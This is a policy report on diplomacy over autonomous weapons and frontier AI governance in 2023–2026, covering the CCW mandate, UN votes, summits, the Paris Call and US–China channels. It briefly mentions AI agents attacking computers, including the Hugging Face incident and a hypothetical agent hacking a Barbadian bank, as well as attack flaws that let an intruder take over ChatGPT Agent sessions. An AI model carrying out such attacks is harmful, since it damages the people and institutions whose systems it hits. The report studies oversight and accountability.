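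The CCW has produced binding rules when the major powers wanted them, as it did with blinding lasers in 1995. Its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### The first ten years

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Many states wanted the 2021 review conference to start treaty negotiations, but it agreed only to more discussion. In 2023 fourteen delegations, nine of them Latin American, submitted a complete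 draft of a sixth protocol, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists among the proposals. The United States and several allies submitted draft articles that would have created no new law. That November the parties agreed on a mandate that let both camps continue their efforts.

### Thirty days of meetings

The group's 2023 mandate, reproduced in CCW (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing published by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament.

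The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, split into two sessions. From the second session onwards it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. According to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the chair said this moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical detail. He also held many informal consultations between sessions. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 contributed little. It lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

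Support for a treaty grew during these three years. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. By August 2026, over 70 had said so, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

However, the December 2025 version of the rolling text from the GGE on LAWS opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This was a weakness because delegations could reopen any paragraph until the last evening, even one they had settled long before.

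### What the September report contains

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after the chair suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report covers the characterization of autonomous weapons and four other matters.

It affirms that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. It calls for control and human judgment. States should exercise both through a responsible chain of command and by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. Developers and armies should reduce risks throughout the weapon's life, including bias in data and AI models and "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine too readily. People remain responsible for the weapon's use.

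For an army that sends an autonomous drone to attack vehicles on a road, this means choosing which vehicles it can attack, on which stretch of road and for how long. But the report sets no maximum for any of these. An army could choose all vehicles on fifty kilometres of road for a whole day, and other states could object only by arguing that the attack broke existing law.

Much of this was not new in 2026. The principle about responsibility dates from 2019, and the group's 2023 report already called for limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The main gains of the thirty days were the characterization and more detail on how to reduce risks. These have some value, because states can hardly write a treaty without agreeing on what it regulates, but they are modest for three years of work.

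### What disappeared at the end

On the Thursday morning, a day and a half before the deadline, the chair circulated a new draft without its former paragraph 34, which he left for possible future negotiations. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, he told delegates that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening existing duties by making them look optional.

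The mandate leaves the document's legal status undecided, which makes it hard for the document to restate a binding rule. Strong wording makes the document look like a treaty, but if the wording is weak, the rule looks like advice.

Austria and Brazil regretted the loss of the paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing and other issues, but both were prepared to accept the rest. Armenia, whose forces suffered heavy losses to imported drones in its 2020 war with Azerbaijan, wanted language on the transfer and diversion of autonomous weapons and did not get it. The omission matters because the argument about armed groups depends on exports.

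Switzerland called the Thursday draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against further dilution. A week later, at the preparatory meeting, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes brought "at last minute" by "a few delegations", which its statement did not name. In a working paper summarised by 日本時事新聞, the ICRC says the experts failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and ended up confirming general principles. According to the ICRC, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text.

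The chair nevertheless called the outcome "a monumental result", and the Dutch government called it a breakthrough (The Hague Insider, *Consensus in Geneva*, 2026). The chair argued that governments with opposed views on a treaty had accepted the same text. But they accepted it partly because it committed them to so little. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that it understood the references to control and human judgment to set no legal standard beyond existing law and not to require constant direct human control.

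### Positions before the Review Conference

The report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Governments proposed very different mandates.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, proposed negotiations on a protocol, with a draft to be ready in 2028. As chair he sought a compromise, although Peru had co-sponsored the 2023 draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft a year earlier and argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements during the talks.

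The United States proposed a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that governments can apply such a document immediately, without ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
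| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". It called the CCW the best place for the subject and said that moving the discussions elsewhere would be counterproductive. States can veto decisions in the CCW, so those that oppose new rules have good reason to prefer it.

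China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" and supported the continued development of rules within the convention, without saying whether they should be binding. It has avoided a firm commitment for years. In 2018 it supported a ban, but its definition covered only weapons that were impossible to switch off, which almost no army would want.

Britain warmly welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but it did not ask for a treaty. France reminded the expert group that the report was not a treaty, but saw in it elements that could later make up an instrument. In 2022 France and Germany, with several other European states, had proposed ruling out weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating the rest. On substance, their position is closer to Austria's than to that of the United States, though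 neither France nor Germany was among the seven states that asked for a protocol within a year.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties to the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. The final document does not record who objected, but Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold writes in favour of a treaty, but the newsletter gives the most detailed public account of the closed meetings that followed.

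A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. By Thursday evening, however, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

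On Friday afternoon a new version offered a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is already a framework. Overnight, the majority gave up one point after another. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still had the parties "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but both phrases were gone by half past three. Russia had reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

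The conference adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. It will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. It must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The group meets next from 1 to 5 March 2027 and reports in 2028. It will have twenty days to write the instrument, ten fewer than it had for the elements.

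### Progress or collapse?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" (statement reprinted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to look elsewhere.

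These readings compare the outcome with different baselines. It is an advance on the 2023 mandate, since the group may now draft an instrument and not just its elements, and must address the question of legal force by 2028, but it is a defeat compared with what most of the speakers in Geneva wanted.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" in the CCW text may matter less than the reactions to it imply. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding one five years later. The CCW text's more serious weakness is that, unlike the cybercrime mandate, it does not name a convention as the goal.

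Talks can succeed even when the legal form is left open. In December 2002 the CCW parties agreed to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war without settling whether it would bind them, and within a year they had adopted a protocol. Both the United States and Russia later joined it. But that protocol dealt with clearing up unexploded shells after a war, and neither country has shown similar willingness to accept new limits on autonomous weapons. Either can block a binding protocol in 2028 just as easily as in 2026. Unless one of them changes its mind, the most likely result is a non-binding document close to the American proposal, or no document at all.

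A non-binding document would still be useful if it gave numbers or procedures where the September report gives only headings. For example, it could list the tests an army should run before it deploys a weapon without a radio link. The March session should show whether the major powers will discuss that kind of detail.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions on autonomous weapons by majority vote, and no state has a veto, but the resolutions don't bind its members. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on these weapons every autumn since 2023.

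| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A UN report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Completion of the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument |

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea cast the five votes against on 29 October 2026, and China abstained. The committee's drafts go to the full Assembly, which usually votes in December with similar results. In December 2025, the Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

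Support has stayed high even as the requests have become more demanding, which is some evidence that the majority sincerely supports what it votes for. The main change has been in the position of the United States, which voted in favour under President Biden and against under President Trump.

The 2026 resolution, which 163 governments supported, calls for "an instrument" without saying whether it should be legally binding, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for a treaty. It also asks the CCW to negotiate the instrument, and every opponent has a veto there except North Korea, which is not a party. Three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to one. Some of the others are not CCW parties and may not have had a chance to speak, but many governments evidently find it easier to vote for negotiations in New York than to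 press for them in Geneva.

Opinion polls have a similar limit. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for such rules. It is also easy to tell a pollster that weapons should be under control, and that answer doesn't show whether people would give up a weapon that a hostile neighbour keeps.

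### Summits and the Political Declaration

Governments that could not agree on law have also tried political promises. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military AI, including the targeting software that the CCW characterization leaves out.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, around 60 states endorsed a short call to action, including the United States and China. About as many endorsed a longer "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

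The summits lost support as their documents became more specific, although the change of government in Washington partly explains the decline. None of the documents is legally binding, but that was not enough to keep the major powers' support.

The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to:

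- review the legality of their military AI
- put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses
- test systems throughout their working lives
- train the people who use them
- keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The declaration resembles the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, so American officials were already supposed to do most of what it calls for. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not Russia or China. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American diplomats dropped that passage before other states signed up in November 2023.

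Such promises can still spread good practice. A small army that has never tested an AI system can learn from one that has, and officers in allied armies get used to asking the same questions. But the declaration has no inspectors, reporting duty or complaints procedure. Most of its members are American allies, so it has very little effect on the armies they are most likely to fight.

### A treaty without the major powers

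If consensus blocks a treaty in the CCW, willing states can negotiate one elsewhere, as they have done twice. The CCW tightened its rules on landmines in 1996 but would not ban them, so Canada invited governments to sign a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed. In 2006 the CCW declined to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. Norway opened separate talks in 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin the following year.

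Both treaties changed what their members did. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed all of the nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions they declared. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed.

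The landmine ban also had some effect on states that stayed out. The United States has not joined the treaty, but for many years it hardly used anti-personnel mines, and it had already stopped exporting them in 1992. Companies that sell to many countries also can't ignore a ban that most of their customers have joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, ended production in 2016 and cited the political climate.

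This influence weakened when a large war began in Europe. The United States has sent Ukraine cluster munitions since 2023 and anti-personnel mines since 2024. Ukraine had joined the landmine treaty and could not leave it during the war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its participation, a step the treaty does not provide for. Recorded casualties rose again, to more than 6,000 in 2024.

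In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. A working paper prepared ahead of the treaty's 2026 review conference in Laos acknowledged the withdrawal and a slower rate of accession (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026). According to another of the convention's papers, states outside the treaty have increased their use, transfer and production of cluster munitions, causing new casualties (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

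The five states that have left the landmine treaty are about 3% of its membership, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. But the damage is greater than that share suggests, because a promise not to use a weapon matters most in countries that might have to fight, and less in those like Panama that give up very little by accepting a ban.

### What such a treaty could do for autonomous weapons

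A treaty made outside the CCW would best address the moral argument against autonomous weapons. Its members would not need Russian or American consent to renounce those that target people, as the Red Cross proposes, or to refuse to make, buy or host them. The treaty's effect on war would depend on who joined, but a member that went to war would spare some people whom its autonomous weapons might otherwise have killed.

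An agreement without the United States and China would do little to prevent escalation, since limits on New Zealand's navy don't prevent a clash between American and Chinese ships. It also wouldn't do much to keep autonomous drones from armed groups if big exporters stayed out. Turkey, for example, opposes a binding instrument, and its Kargu-2 drones reached Libya in breach of an embargo.

The comparison with mines is also too hopeful in one respect. Campaigners could photograph mine victims and show generals that mines were of limited use to a modern army. Autonomous weapons have few confirmed victims so far, and armies expect to need them more each year. A government may find it harder to give up a weapon its war plans depend on than one it was already phasing out.

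Allies of the United States would also face a practical difficulty. A Belgian officer serving under an American commander might help plan an attack with a weapon that Belgium had banned. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty addresses this problem. It lets members take part in operations with states outside the treaty but forbids them to use the weapon themselves. Campaigners disliked the clause, but few NATO members would join a treaty on autonomous weapons without a similar one.

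Japan made the case for waiting in its 2024 submission to the UN, which asked for effective rules rather than legally binding ones and said that countries with advanced technology had to take part. A protocol that Russia, China and North Korea ignored would restrict Japan but not the armies it fears. This is a good reason for Japan not to join a treaty without them, but Ireland and Mexico have no comparable neighbour and would lose little by going ahead.

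Willing states could also use the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020. The Assembly is open to every UN member, so the major powers can take part in the drafting and join later. They can't block the vote, but they can stay away, as all nine nuclear-armed states did from the Assembly's 2017 talks on a nuclear ban.

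Supporters could keep both routes open by preparing a text outside the CCW while the expert group works, then offering it for signature if the group recommends nothing binding in 2028. That would give the United States and Russia a reason to bargain, because their refusal in Geneva would no longer stop other countries from writing the rules. The main drawback of waiting is that armies would have two more years to buy these weapons and build their plans around them.

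## What talks on frontier AI have produced

Governments have discussed frontier AI only since 2023, but in many more forums than they use for autonomous weapons. The weapons talks have one main forum, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. Frontier AI has a series of summits, a network of government testers, two UN bodies, a European convention, a reporting scheme for companies and, since September 2026, an agreement on a channel between Washington and Beijing. These efforts have produced useful science, some joint testing and many promises. No agreement between states requires a frontier developer to pass a safety test before it releases a model.

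### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no fixed members, staff or voting rules. The host picks the theme, drafts a statement and invites governments to endorse it, and an endorsement creates no legal duty.

| Summit | Official name | Who endorsed the main statement | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Recognition of catastrophic risks, and a joint scientific report |
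| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits |

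The Seoul summit came closest to producing a rule for developers. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. They also promised to publish their methods before the Paris summit nine months later.

At the Seoul summit, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and this seems to have led some of them to do so. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in the days before the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise did not prompt those. Several smaller signatories missed the deadline.

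Each company still sets its own risk threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the model's safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The governments in Seoul had not appointed anyone to settle such disputes.

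After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. France wanted to attract investment and promote AI for public purposes. Britain, which had started the series, refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. India concentrated on access and development. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

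Part of the explanation is that the talks grew to include more governments that had no frontier developers and cared more about getting the technology than about restraining it. The change of government in Washington also mattered. The Trump administration rejected the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one, which committed it to very little.

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in autumn 2026, chiefly because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the warnings from company heads that followed. The summits had little to do with it. At the UN General Assembly that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Switzerland is to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

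### The network of government testers

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing frontier models around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024, ten members launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had removed from their own names earlier that year.

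The network compares test methods and runs joint exercises. Two laboratories can test the same model for the same danger and get different results because one translated the questions badly or scored the answers more leniently. In 2025 members tested models together in ten languages, partly to find such differences. This work is necessary because an agreement on a common safety threshold would be of little use if every country measured the risk differently.

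The network can't demand access to a model or delay its release. Individual institutes have had more visible effects when companies have given them access. In 2025 the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another known type of attack, the flaws could have let an intruder take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that government testing can make a product safer, but the testing was arranged between one company and its own government. It doesn't show that a developer would accept a finding that delayed its work by months.

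### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can set rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every member state.

The panel overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, says that report accomplished a great deal in a short time but had a narrow scope and a limited set of participants. The paper also predicts that scientific agreement will be harder to reach than on climate change, because AI's effects are harder to measure and more entangled in rivalry between states.

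The UN panel has a broader mandate from governments, but the rivalry was already visible in the vote to appoint its members. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Joint science is most useful if it brings the risk estimates of rival governments closer together, as in the two-state race game, and that will be difficult for a panel whose appointment the United States opposed.

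On 22 November 2026 the panel released a brief on helping countries build their own AI capacity. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the brief recommends that countries test systems in their own languages, because models perform far worse and can be less safe in many of them, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. Even a government that has no frontier developer and can't inspect how a model was trained can check whether the finished model gives dangerous answers in its citizens' language.

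The Global Dialogue first met in July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. Including them is the Dialogue's main achievement so far, and it partly answers the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules. It is too early to expect either body to change what developers do.

### A convention and a questionnaire

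The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only dedicated AI treaty. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, but China took no part. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

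Signing the convention does not oblige a government to apply it. The convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and a year after it opened for signature no signatory had ratified it. Governments that ratify must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have a way to assess risks. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's duties directly and taking "other appropriate measures", so it could rely largely on laws it already has. The convention excludes defence, and it would do more to protect people from harms such as a wrongly refused welfare payment than from a model that escapes human control.

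In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025, and 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published their first answers that April. Companies describe in their own words how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents.

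A customer or regulator can now compare companies' answers to the same questions, which was hard when each company chose what to publish. But participation is voluntary, companies assess themselves, and a poor answer carries no penalty. The scheme has changed what some companies disclose, though it is much harder to tell whether it has changed how they build models, since many were already doing what they described.

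### The Norwegian and Finnish call

In September 2026, Norway and Finland began gathering governments that wanted stronger rules. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists its first signatories, who were leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among them. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

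The call recommends that companies have safety protocols that require testing before deployment, and that they give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also recommends that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members explore creating an international institution. This institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's abilities cross a threshold.

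The third request goes further than anything the summits produced, but it is only for governments to "explore" the idea. Because the first request makes testing part of protocols that companies develop, it leaves open whether the law would require the testing or companies would impose it on themselves.

Turkey signed the call, although it opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Both positions fit its interests, because Turkey exports armed drones but has no leading frontier developer that the proposed rules would slow down.

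### Who signed in Paris

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory states on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

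The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta had signed the American companies' accord at the White House six weeks earlier, so their absence from Paris doesn't show that they reject voluntary commitments. They may prefer to make them to their own government.

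The promises vary a good deal in strength:

- Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, even during training or internal use.
- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public repository.
- Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with existing practices.
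- Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks.
- On serious incidents, signatories see value in sharing information and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen, whereas many laws apply only once a model is on the market. But OpenAI had already halted training that September, so it probably had to change little to sign. The standard format could be more useful. If two developers report the same test in the same way, a government can see which model is more dangerous. The testing network could help design the format.

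The Call also promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this promise requires nothing in a country without such standards. The Call sets no deadlines and no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA criticised it as weak.

The wording differed between versions. The Canadian version says that governments and companies urgently need results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) add "verification" to that list, but none of the three specifies who would verify what.

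### Bridgetown and Guterres's request

The UN and the government of Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 people took part, from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and did not intend to discuss military uses. At the summit, Guterres nevertheless repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to allAfrica.

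Many of the speakers were worried about countries that buy AI but don't make it. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that, according to the World Bank, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. An attack that a bank in Frankfurt could contain in an afternoon might therefore close a bank in a poorer country for weeks.

In an interview, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the cut-off to be a condition of sale. It would work for a model running on the developer's servers, because Barbados could block access to them. It would not stop an agent attacking from abroad, or affect an open-weight model that people in Barbados had already downloaded.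 On compensation, governments that signed the Paris Call recognised that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm that crosses borders, but they didn't say who should be.

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips, so that every country would have basic computing power. These requests are sensible, but they would mostly change what donors do rather than what frontier developers do.

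Guterres wants member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). According to allAfrica, countries would agree on safety measures, test methods and standards, and require a minimum of openness from developers. Independent evaluators would check the advanced models, and countries without the means to apply the framework would get help.

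He did not say which models would count as advanced, who would evaluate them, or what would happen if a developer refused to let the evaluators in. Gill had explained three days earlier that the proposal was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Independent oversight therefore seems unlikely to be more than advice, because a developer could ignore a finding it disliked unless its own government had given that finding legal force.

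On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that states should urgently begin negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he again asked only for a framework (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). One likely reason is that negotiators have had twelve years to settle what the weapons talks are about. Another may be that many governments would not currently discuss anything stronger than a non-binding framework for frontier AI.

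A year is enough for part of the proposal. Within months of Chernobyl, states agreed on a text for early warning of nuclear accidents, and a similar text on AI incidents would need few new institutions. Independent evaluation would take longer because evaluators would need access to some of the world's most valuable secrets. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the proposal. The second Global Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, would be an obvious place to discuss it, but the Dialogue has no power to adopt it.

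### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have reached three public understandings on AI, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The table shows what is known about each.

| Understanding | Evidence | Does China's version match? | Main thing left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024: people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments | Yes | How far AI may shape warnings and advice |
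| Washington, September 2026: a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Written accounts by both governments | Yes, apart from small differences in wording | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: people should be involved in major military actions | Spoken account by one American official | Unconfirmed in the American account | "Involved" and "major" |

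American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement probably changed nothing in the United States, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy had already gone further, promising to keep a person involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. It mattered mainly because China had not said this before at that level, and because it showed that the two governments could agree on a statement about military AI.

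Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents, and China's State Council published nearly the same text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and schedules the next exchange by November. The Chinese version uses "AI" and schedules the exchange in November. The White House evidently means AI in general, but its wording could cause trouble if someone later argued that the channel was only for superintelligent systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

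Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. China might well want to hear about another case like the Hugging Face incident, because the next swarm of agents could attack Chinese computers, but the United States might want to keep it secret, because a full report would reveal what its best agents can do.

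When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum with an annex specifying the cables and teleprinters. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. The AI channel still lacks an equivalent of the 1971 agreement. It also depends on someone answering, and in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

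Unlike a missing missile, which a government would know about itself, most AI incidents come to a government's attention through companies. Even New York's law, which is stricter than California's, will give developers three days to report a serious incident. Washington could therefore learn of one too late to warn Beijing over a hotline in the first hour. Each country needs a faster domestic reporting rule before the channel can handle fast-moving incidents.

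Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. In a television interview the next day, Bessent described a new understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved". The report contains no agreed text or Chinese confirmation. Xi had said in Washington that AI should always remain under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't mention armed forces.

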